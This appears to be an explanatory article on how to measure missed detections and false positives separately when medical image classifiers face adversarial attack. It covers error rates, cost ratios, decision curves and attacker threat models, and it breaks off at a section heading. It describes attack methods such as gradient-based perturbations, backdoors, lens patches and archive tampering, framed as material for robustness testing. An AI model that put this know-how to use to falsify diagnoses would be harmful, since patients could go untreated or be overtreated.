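# Measuring missed detections and false positives in medical image classifiers under adversarial attack

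## The two error rates and what an attack does to them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and reports whether it shows a given disease. Most are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training tunes these weights on images whose diagnosis doctors already know. A classifier can make two kinds of error. A missed detection occurs when it labels a diseased image normal, and the patient may go untreated as a result. A false positive occurs when it labels a normal image diseased, and the patient may go through further scans, a biopsy or even treatment they don't need.

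Both errors happen in ordinary use. Someone who can alter an image before it reaches the classifier can also cause them deliberately, often with changes a radiologist would not notice. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. A disease-to-normal attack is meant to cause a missed detection, and a normal-to-disease attack a false positive. Since the two errors do different harm, a test of the classifier has to count them separately.

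### From image to result

The classifier gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, which should rise with the signs of disease. Whoever deploys the classifier chooses an operating threshold, and the system reports disease for every image that scores at or above it. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give an example in *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance metrics for radiologists: an image that scores 0.6 counts as diseased at a threshold of 0.5 and as normal at a threshold of 0.7. They add that the score need not match the true likelihood of disease. A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of disease only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 60% of the images with that score are diseased.

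To check whether a result is right, a tester needs the true answer from another source, such as a biopsy. Doctors used to call that source the gold standard, but according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, many now prefer "reference standard" because they doubt that such tests are always right. Any mistake in the reference standard carries over into every rate computed from it.

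A classifier's result can be positive or negative, and the patient may or may not have the disease, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 1%, so 100 have cancer and 9,900 do not, and the classifier gets 10% of each group wrong.

| | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports cancer | 90 true positives | 990 false positives | 1,080 |
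| Classifier reports normal | 10 missed detections (false negatives) | 8,910 true negatives | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Statisticians call this layout a confusion matrix, and many of the metrics in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) are ratios of its cells.

Each error rate comes from one column of the table. The missed-detection rate is the share of images with disease that the classifier calls normal, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Medical papers more often give its complement, sensitivity, which is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of images without disease that the classifier calls diseased, here 990 out of 9,900, also 10%. Its complement, specificity, is 90%.

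A patient who has a result wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which can be calculated from the rows of the table. Of the 1,080 people the classifier flags, 90 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is 8.3%. Of the 8,920 it clears, 8,910 are free of cancer, so the negative predictive value is 99.9%. More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the classifier is right about 90% of healthy people, because the 10% it wrongly flags outnumber all the people with cancer by almost ten to one.

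Predictive values therefore depend on prevalence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the figures above, the positive predictive value is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. At a prevalence of 50%, the same classifier would have a value of 90%. This matters because, as Klontzas and colleagues report, studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use a test set in which about half the patients have the disease. Their example is an approved program that detects blood clots in the lungs with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. To a first approximation, sensitivity and specificity do not change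 with prevalence, although Monaghan and colleagues note that differences in study design and population can change them.

Changing the threshold moves the two error rates in opposite directions. Monaghan and colleagues studied 2,162 men who had a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer. Their test divides the level of a protein in the blood by the volume of the prostate. It isn't an image classifier, but a threshold works the same way on any score. At a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 0.4% of significant cancers and flagged 97% of the men without significant cancer. At 0.08 the rates were 2% and 84%, and at 0.15 they were 28% and 43%. No threshold in that range keeps both rates low, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a cancer.

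The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means perfect separation. The area is useful for comparing two classifiers, but a hospital runs its classifier at one threshold, and the area does not give either error rate at that threshold. Klontzas and colleagues say that a change in the area has little direct clinical meaning.

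Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, mostly reflects results in the larger group, which in screening is the healthy patients. In the screening example, accuracy is 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Calling every patient normal would raise it to 99% but miss all 100 cancers. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* gives a similar example with a hypothetical "Blind Cardiologist", who cannot see the heart tracings he is reading but knows that about 2% of people have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. He picks 2% of the patients at random and reaches an accuracy of 96.1%.

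### What an adversarial perturbation is

The attacks considered here change the image so that its score lands on the other side of the threshold, and they leave the classifier and the threshold unchanged. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the adversarial perturbation. The classifier must get x + δ wrong, and the distance between x and x + δ must be at most ε, the perturbation budget.

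The budget depends on how we measure distance. The most common measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker make each pixel at most two levels lighter or darker. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested medical images at five budgets and describe 2/255 as nearly imperceptible and 32/255 as clearly visible. Another common measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

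Changing each pixel by only two brightness levels can alter a classifier's output because the small effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score. If an attacker lightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε, every change raises the sum. For an image with n pixels and weights whose average absolute value is m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. This increase can be large even when ε is small, because an image can have a very large number of pixels.

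In an invented example, a grey image has 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), each weight has size 0.01, and the budget is 2/255. The attack can then move the sum by about 3.9. The image shows disease, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.88, which corresponds to a sum of 2 under the usual logistic function. By shifting each pixel against the sign of its weight, the attacker lowers the sum to about −1.9 and the score to 0.13. At any ordinary threshold the classifier now misses the disease, though no pixel has changed by more than two levels.

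Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each pixel randomly goes up or down by two levels, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.02. The computed perturbation moves it about 220 times as far. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. So a classifier that handles grainy images well may still fail under attack.

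A change of scanner also differs from an attack, because nobody has chosen the alteration to cause an error. Another machine, or another hospital's imaging protocol, may alter the whole image far more than an attacker would risk, and either error rate may rise as a result. The remedy is to check the classifier on local images, as Klontzas and colleagues recommend. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), also excludes failures that arise without an adversary.

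NIST also classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an image before a trained classifier processes it. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the adversary tampers with the training data or the model itself. A backdoor is a type of poisoning attack that needs access at both stages. The attacker plants a pattern in the training images and later adds the same pattern to a patient's image to trigger the error. A tester who applies small perturbations to images could easily miss a backdoor because they wouldn't know what pattern to look for. The adversarial perturbations in this section are all evasion attacks.

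### White-box, black-box and the standard test attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier itself, including its weights, so he can calculate how each pixel affects the score and choose which pixels to lighten. In a black-box attack, he lacks that access. He may be able to submit images and watch the scores, or he may build a perturbation on a surrogate, a different network that he controls, and hope that it transfers to the target.

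Transferred attacks often work, though less well than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attacks on small colour photographs of everyday objects. The network classified 46% of the photographs correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box attacks. A black-box result alone can make a classifier look safer than it is against an attacker who has a copy of it.

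Testers mostly use one of a few published attacks. All of them are designed to increase the loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's output is from the true label and that training is meant to reduce. In a test with two classes, the same attack therefore lowers the score of a diseased image and raises the score of a normal one.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the oldest of the standard attacks. It calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, then changes all the pixels at once by the full budget. It raised the error rate of a simple two-class classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with a budget large enough to make the changes visible. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method is designed for speed and that repeating it in smaller steps gives better results.

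Projected gradient descent repeats a small step, each time pulling any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it and recalculating the direction from the new image. It is often run from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images and reached much the same loss nearly every time, which led them to conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, so their results don't show whether the conjecture holds for mammograms.

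Projected gradient descent does not always find the worst case. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute its failures to a fixed step size and to the usual loss function, whose gradient is rounded to zero when a classifier is extremely confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Their AutoAttack combines two improved versions of projected gradient descent with a third white-box attack and a black-box attack that uses only the scores returned for submitted images. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) than the original papers had reported.

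Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, but part of it needs to be adapted for medical classifiers that choose only between disease and normal. One of its loss functions divides by a quantity that involves the third-highest class score, and these classifiers have only two classes.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Most of this literature reports robust accuracy, which, like ordinary accuracy, doesn't distinguish missed detections from false positives. This is a worse problem under attack because the attacker can choose which errors to cause. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening patients, suppose an attacker changes 90 correct results. If these are the 90 cancers the classifier had detected, it now misses all 100. If they are 90 healthy patients instead, false positives rise from 990 to 1,080 and the classifier still detects 90 cancers. Accuracy falls from 90% to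 89.1% in both cases.

Published results can be ambiguous in the same way. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, attacked networks that read chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, but their results tables give only average accuracy. For one large network, ResNet-50, projected gradient descent cut accuracy on the X-rays from 96.90% to 0.83%. If the test set had a fair share of both classes, accuracy that low means the network misclassified nearly every image in each. On the skin images, the same network's accuracy fell from 95.20% to 43.63%. If half of those images showed diseased lesions, the network could have missed every diseased lesion and flagged 13% of the normal ones, flagged every normal lesion and missed 13% of the diseased ones, or done anything in between.

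Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives diseased and normal images equal weight however many there are of each. But it doesn't distinguish missed detections from false positives, because swapping the two error rates leaves it unchanged. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, advises testers who cannot assign a weight to each kind of error to validate each class separately. For a classifier under attack, that means measuring one error rate on the diseased images and another on the normal ones.

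## Setting the relative cost of a missed disease and a false alarm

If one classifier misses fewer cancers and another raises fewer false alarms, their error rates alone can't show which is better. Someone first has to decide how many false alarms do as much harm as one missed detection. This number, the cost ratio, also determines the probability of disease above which a classifier should raise an alarm.

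### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, which lists the cost of each possible result for each true state of the patient. With a cost ratio of 20 to 1, and no cost for correct results, the matrix is:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports disease | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier reports normal | 20 | 0 |

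Elkan's rule is to choose the result with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a missed detection (a false negative). A report of disease is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A report of normal has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Reporting disease is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

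p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

At 20 to 1, the classifier should report disease whenever its probability exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% gives a ratio of 19 to 1, and a threshold of 50% means that the two errors are equally harmful.

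The cost of an error is how much worse it is than the correct result for the same patient. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) writes the two costs as differences: the cost of a missed detection minus that of a true positive, and the cost of a false positive minus that of a true negative. This helps prevent double counting. If a false alarm has a net cost of 1, a tester who assigns a cost of 20 to each missed cancer and a benefit of 20 to each detected one has set a ratio of 40 to 1, not 20 to 1.

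The formula gives a threshold for the probability of disease, which equals the operating threshold only if the classifier's scores are well calibrated for the patients it will be used on. Suppose the scores are calibrated on a test set in which half the images show disease, and a hospital then uses the classifier where prevalence is 1%. A true probability of 4.8% then corresponds to a score of about 0.83, so setting the operating threshold at 0.048 would raise far more false alarms than a ratio of 20 to 1 justifies. If calibration is in doubt, the tester can compute the expected cost at many thresholds on a separate set of images, weighted to the hospital's prevalence, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) notes that this amounts to recalibrating the classifier.

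### Expected cost and net benefit

In the screening example of 10,000 patients, the classifier missed 10 cancers and raised 990 false alarms. If one missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, the classifier's expected cost is 10 × 20 + 990 = 1,190, measured in false alarms. Recalling nobody for further tests would miss all 100 cancers and cost 2,000. Recalling everybody would miss none but cost 9,900.

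Medical papers more often report net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a patient or doctor would choose to act. The last term is the odds at that threshold, which is 1 divided by the cost ratio. For the screening classifier, net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099/20 = 0.00405, equivalent to detecting about 40 cancers per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. Recalling nobody has a net benefit of 0, and recalling everybody has a net benefit of 0.01 − 0.99/20 = −0.0395.

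Expected cost and net benefit put the three options in the same order, and they always will once prevalence and the cost ratio are fixed. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals prevalence minus a rescaled expected cost. In the notation used here:

net benefit = prevalence − expected cost / (n × cost ratio)

For the classifier, this is 0.01 − 1,190/200,000, which again gives 0.00405. Since prevalence, n and the ratio are the same for every classifier in the comparison, a classifier with a lower cost always has a higher net benefit.

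The equivalence does not hold when a comparison mixes populations or ratios. A perfect classifier has a net benefit equal to the prevalence, so it would score 0.01 in this screening programme and 0.30 in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) lists this as a disadvantage of the measure. Millard and colleagues also warn against averaging net benefit across thresholds without first deciding how much weight to give each threshold.

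Test sets with extra diseased images cause a related problem. Suppose half the images in a test set show disease and the screening classifier still gets 10% of each group wrong. At 20 to 1, its net benefit is 0.4475, while recalling everybody scores 0.475. Recalling everybody therefore looks better on this test, even though its weighted errors in the real screening population total more than eight times the classifier's. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, found a similar bias when they tested a breast cancer risk model on samples enriched with cases. They removed it by weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance of being sampled. If the images of each class are otherwise representative, a tester can instead put the two error rates and the hospital's own prevalence into the formula.

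### Decision curves

People rarely agree on one ratio, so Vickers and colleagues calculate net benefit over a range of ratios, a method called decision curve analysis. They choose a threshold probability, count every patient whose predicted risk is at or above it as positive, and compute net benefit using the odds corresponding to that threshold. They repeat this for other thresholds and plot the results beside the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The best option at each threshold is the one with the highest net benefit.

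The main example in Vickers and colleagues' paper uses 740 men who were referred for prostate biopsy because of a raised blood marker. About a quarter of them had cancer. Selecting men for biopsy with a statistical model did better than a biopsy for everyone once the threshold reached about 10%, and better than a biopsy for no one up to about 90%. Vickers and colleagues thought most men's own thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, which means treating a missed cancer as 9 to 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The model was the best option across that range, so they did not need to choose a single ratio.

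A deployed image classifier usually runs at one fixed operating threshold, so its counts of true and false positives stay the same along the curve and only the penalty for false positives changes. The screening classifier beats recalling nobody when the cost ratio is above 11 to 1, and it beats recalling everybody when the ratio is below 891 to 1. These limits correspond to threshold probabilities of 8.3%, which is the classifier's positive predictive value, and 0.11%, which is the chance that a patient it clears has cancer. A doctor who would act only on a risk above 8.3% would not recall a patient even after a positive result, and a doctor who would act on a risk below 0.11% would recall patients whatever the classifier reported.

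The curve is less reliable when it is based on fewer diseased patients. Vickers and colleagues drew repeated samples from their biopsy data and calculated net benefit at a threshold of 15%. With 100 cancers per sample, the middle 90% of the results ran from 0.144 to 0.180. With 20 cancers, they ran from 0.116 to 0.222.

### Where published ratios come from

Some clinical guidelines imply a ratio between the harm of a missed disease and the harm of a false alarm. In BI-RADS, the reporting system for breast imaging in the United States, radiologists need not recommend a biopsy if the probability of cancer is below 2%. This threshold implies that missing a cancer is 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

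Other estimates are inferred from radiologists' decisions. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, used data from DMIST, a large trial of digital mammography in which 0.59% of the women had cancer. They assumed that radiologists already recall women at the point that gives the best overall outcome. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is the gain in sensitivity per small increase in the false positive rate. Dividing the number of healthy women per cancer, about 168, by this slope gives the cost of a missed cancer relative to a false positive. The slope was close to 1, and their preferred estimate is 162 to 1, with other analyses giving 66 to 227. The result depends entirely on the assumption that current practice is right. If fear of lawsuits makes radiologists recall too many women, the estimate will overstate the relative cost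 of a missed cancer.

In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 Dutch radiologists scored mammograms for suspicion during their normal work, producing 40,829 records. They marked 2.26% of the readings as abnormal. Raising that rate by half a percentage point would find an estimated 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 readings, or one for about every 35 extra false positives. Lowering it by the same amount would miss an estimated 0.27 more cancers per 1,000, or one for about every 18 false positives avoided. A programme that chooses to keep its present rate is therefore treating a missed cancer as roughly 18 to 35 times as bad as a false positive.

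van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the Dutch rate strikes the best balance, because the gain in detected cancers levels off at about that point. But a bend in a curve can't show how much a cancer is worth. By the American estimate of 162 to 1, the Dutch radiologists should recall more women.

Researchers can also ask people directly how they weigh the two errors. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel. The "enhanced" version found one more cancer per 5,000 people but produced more false positives, and the researchers kept increasing the number of false positives. The median participant accepted up to 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer. The median was 1,250 for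 professionals and 4,250 for patients, which was the highest number offered. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median for both groups combined was only 6.

Most of the gap between 2,250 and 6 comes from prevalence rather than from a judgement about how much worse cancer is than a polyp. Participants accepted a fall in specificity of 45 percentage points for cancer and 15 for polyps, a threefold difference. The same gain in sensitivity found 125 times as many people with polyps as with cancer, because polyps are that much more common. Multiplying 3 by 125 gives the full 375-fold gap. Participants also saw the absolute numbers, but they may have reacted mainly to the percentages.

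Participants' answers also depended on what they knew. When Boone and colleagues gave another reminder of the possible harms to those who had accepted even the lowest specificity for cancer, about a third changed their minds. A quarter of all participants still refused to give up cancer detection for any improvement in specificity offered.

*US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000), a much-cited survey of 479 women, found that 63% thought 500 or more false positives per life saved was reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. *Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms* (Kerlikowske and Ernster, 2000) objected that the survey had not described the physical and psychological effects of a false positive. Boone and colleagues cite the survey as showing that women would accept 500 false positives to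 avoid one missed cancer, but the question was about lives saved. Since finding a cancer does not always save a life, the ratio per missed cancer should be lower.

Health-economic models estimate the harm of each error in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. A German model, *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, deducts 0.105 from a woman's quality of life for five weeks after a positive result, or about 0.01 of a year. If a missed cancer took away an average of one quality-adjusted year, a figure invented for this example, the ratio would be 100 to 1. A review for the Canadian screening task force, *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, estimates that knowing one has had a false positive lowers quality of life by 0.03 to 0.04. If that loss lasted a whole year, the ratio would fall to between 25 and 33 to 1. The ratio can therefore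 change fourfold depending on how long a false alarm is assumed to reduce quality of life.

The table shows what several of these ratios would mean for the screening classifier. It is only an illustration, because each study covered a particular disease and follow-up test.

| Basis of the ratio | Cost ratio | Threshold probability | Cheapest choice in the screening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices about polyps (Boone and colleagues) | 6 | 14% | Recall nobody |
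| Dutch mammography practice (van der Waal and colleagues) | 18–35 | 2.8–5.3% | Use the classifier |
| BI-RADS biopsy threshold | 49 | 2% | Use the classifier |
| US mammography practice (Abbey and colleagues) | 162 | 0.6% | Use the classifier |
| Choices about bowel cancer (Boone and colleagues) | 2,250 | 0.04% | Recall everybody |

Even for mammography, the Dutch and American figures differ by a factor of five to nine. A tester should therefore use the ratio from the clinical setting where the classifier will run, and check the result against a range of ratios. The 20 to 1 ratio in the screening example is a round number near the low end for mammography.

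### What a false positive costs

The harms of false positives add up, even though a high ratio can make them look trivial. According to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, about 20% of European women screened every two years between 50 and 69 will have a false positive, and 3% will have a biopsy because of one. Only 64% of women recalled because of a false alarm got the all-clear within six months.

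Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women with false positive results. Eighteen months after screening, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose mammogram had been negative. Of the 30 who had a biopsy, 8 had breast pain and 10 had reduced sexual sensitivity. Seven women called the false positive the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Yet 98% would attend another screening, and most remembered the episode as a minor and temporary strain.

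Studies differ on how long the distress lasts. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports European studies that still found effects after three years and an American study in which anxiety was gone within a year. In *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway*, most differences had disappeared by six months, but fewer than half of the invited women responded.

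Some follow-up tests are dangerous. Boone and colleagues told their participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 patient in 500. If every false positive led to a colonoscopy, the 2,250 that the median participant accepted for one more detected cancer would cause four or five perforations. False alarms also use up appointments and specialists' time, so patients who do have cancer may wait longer for a diagnosis. A ratio based only on harm to the patient with the false alarm omits this delay.

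Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have troubled the patient, who may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. It counts as a true positive, so raising specificity does not prevent it. It also makes the average detection less valuable, and in the formula of Millard and colleagues it lowers the cost of a missed detection relative to a true positive. A ratio set as if every detected cancer were a benefit will be too high.

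False positives may do more harm than missed detections when a positive result leads straight to drastic treatment. Millard and colleagues give major cancer surgery as a case for a high threshold. The same could apply to an image classifier that confirms a suspected tumour before surgeons remove an organ, with no further biopsy, particularly if a patient it wrongly cleared would soon be scanned again. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) uses an example with a threshold of 80%, where one unnecessary treatment is as bad as four missed cases. At a prevalence of 70%, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a net benefit of 0.44, while a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a net benefit of 0.39. For a classifier used to confirm tumours before surgery, a normal-to-disease attack could be more dangerous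 than a disease-to-normal attack.

### Objections to fixing a ratio

Any ratio is subjective, but a hospital can't avoid the judgement by declining to write a number down. When it chooses an operating threshold, it accepts some number of extra false alarms for each further cancer found, as the Dutch figures show. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* makes the same point about any rule that sorts patients into positive and negative, and recommends checking whether the implied ratio is absurd. But the existence of a ratio is no evidence that it is a good one. A hospital may have set its threshold by the number of recall appointments it can staff, in which case the implied ratio mostly reflects its budget.

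Patients also weigh the two errors differently from one another and from professionals. The men in the prostate example might reasonably choose thresholds from 10% to 40%, and the patients questioned about bowel scans accepted more than three times as many false positives as the professionals did. If a decision curve shows that one classifier is best across the whole range of thresholds, these differences don't affect the choice of classifier. If the curves cross, the choice depends on whose values count, and the tester should report where they cross.

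That crossing point is often easier to agree on than a single ratio. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2009), in *An equivalent relative utility metric for evaluating screening mammography*, propose a measure of this kind for comparing imaging systems. The crossing point can be calculated for two tests that Assel and colleagues compare at a prevalence of 20%, one with 95% specificity and 50% sensitivity and the other with 50% specificity and 95% sensitivity. Per 1,000 patients, the more sensitive test misses 90 fewer cases and raises 360 more false alarms, so the two tests are equally good if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a missed case is worse than that should choose the more sensitive test, whether they put the ratio at 10 or 100.

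The hardest objection to answer is that a single ratio does not show who is harmed. The 10 patients with missed cancers and the 990 with false alarms are different people, and an expected cost of 1,190 combines their losses into one number. If most of the false alarms fell on women with dense breasts, the total would not show it. Net benefit has the same limitation. The tester can at least publish the two error counts beside the cost, both overall and for each group of patients.

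### The weights inside AUC, F1 and Youden's index

Summary metrics that don't mention costs still imply a ratio between the cost of a missed disease and the cost of a false alarm. Accuracy counts every error equally, so its ratio is 1 to 1. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. For two-class classifiers, accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was the most common at the third, which is devoted to health.

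Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and testers often choose the threshold that maximises it. In the screening example, each missed cancer lowers the index by 1/100 and each false positive lowers it by 1/9,900, so one missed cancer counts as much as 99 false positives. Balanced accuracy gives the same ratio. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that the ratio changes with prevalence and doubts that it matches what decision-makers want. The ratio is 4 to 1 at a prevalence of 20%, and 1 to 1 in a test set where half the images show disease. Youden's index happens to work fairly well for American mammography, because at a prevalence of 0.59% its ratio is 168 to 1, close to the 162 to 1 that Abbey and colleagues estimated.

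The F1 score is 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The weight it gives a missed case relative to a false alarm depends on how well the classifier already performs. At the margin, detecting one more case raises F1 as much as removing (diseased patients + FP) / TP false positives. For the screening classifier, that is 1,090/90, or about 12. If the classifier raised only 10 false alarms instead of 990, the ratio would drop to about 1.2, although a missed cancer would be just as harmful.

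*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures against two criteria: whether correct probabilities give the best expected score, and whether the measure either is purely statistical or properly accounts for the costs of errors. F1 is the only measure that fails both.

AUC combines the results at every threshold, including thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues, building on earlier work by the statistician David Hand, show that for a calibrated classifier, AUC averages the expected cost over many cost ratios, and the classifier's own scores determine how much each ratio counts. If many images score near 0.02, for instance, AUC gives a lot of weight to the ratio at which a missed disease costs 49 times as much as a false alarm. AUC may therefore weight the cost ratios differently for two classifiers tested on the same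 patients. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* raises the same concern about AUC in studies of CT colonography.

Assel and colleagues compared a sensitive test and a specific test that both have an AUC of 0.725 and a Youden's index of 0.45. The specific test is more accurate, misclassifying 14% of patients against 41% for the sensitive one. But at a threshold of 5%, which would suit a deadly disease with a mild cure, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific test only 0.098. At that threshold, using the specific test is worse than treating everyone without testing, which has a net benefit of 0.158.

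Stating a cost ratio is not enough if the tester then optimises a metric that implies a different ratio. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) trained models to detect opioid misuse from survey answers. One reached 86.7% accuracy while missing 61.5% of the cases. They had chosen a training cost ratio of 3 to 1 from four candidates by a search on validation data. For a second version of the model, they chose the threshold that maximised F1. Neither step required anyone to judge how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

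## Deciding which attacks to test for

Error rates under attack depend on the attacker, so a tester has to describe the attacker before running any attack. Security researchers call this description a threat model. For a medical image classifier, it should state the attacker's goal, the type of error they want to cause (a missed detection or a false positive), what they know about the classifier, where they can access images, how much they may change each image, and how many images they can access.

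### Describing the attacker

*Jekyll* (2021), a paper on forging disease in medical images, describes a threat model in which the attacker wants a patient to appear to have a disease he has chosen. He gets into the hospital's image archive after the scan, needs only that one image, and cannot submit trial images to the classifier. A clinician, an algorithm or both may then read the forgery.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) uses "directional" for attacks that aim at a particular wrong result. When a classifier has only two classes, the tester sets the direction by choosing whether to attack diseased or normal images.

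Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that nearly all the most successful published medical classifiers adapt one of a few standard networks. An attacker without the weights can therefore build a close surrogate. A tester who has the weights should also run white-box attacks, since a vendor can't guarantee that the weights will stay secret.

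The image usually travels from the scanner to the archive and then to the classifier. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, distinguish points where an intruder could alter every scan, such as the archive, from points where only some could be altered, such as one radiologist's computer. An attacker can also act before the image exists. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could stick a patterned patch on the camera lens so that a classifier classifies every retina as diseased. If the camera computed a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, the hospital could detect later changes, but not the patch.

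The point of access also affects what the perturbation budget means. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) shrank mammograms of up to 4096 by 3328 pixels to 1728 by 1408 or less before classifying them. An attacker with access to the image archive would alter the full-size image, so the perturbation would have to survive the shrinking. A tester who perturbs the smaller version assumes that the attacker can alter the classifier's input directly. The mammograms also had 16-bit brightness values, so a budget of 2/255 of the full range allows a change of 514 levels, compared with two in an 8-bit image. The threat model should give the budget as a share of the brightness range and specify which version of the image it applies to.

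Some changes don't fit a pixel budget. Rotating a photograph of a mole alters many pixels by large amounts, yet a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, and a well-chosen angle alone can change a classifier's result. If the attacker takes the photographs, the tester should include rotations.

Attacking one patient may mean altering several images. A mammography examination usually has four, two of each breast. If the classifier flags a patient whenever any image looks suspicious, an attacker can cause a false alarm by altering one image, but must alter both images of a breast to hide a cancer that shows in both. The attacker may also have to alter later scans. Doctors usually order another CT scan when they find a large lung nodule, so an attacker who added the nodule to the first scan would have to add it to the next one, perhaps slightly bigger.

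### Which motives lead to which error
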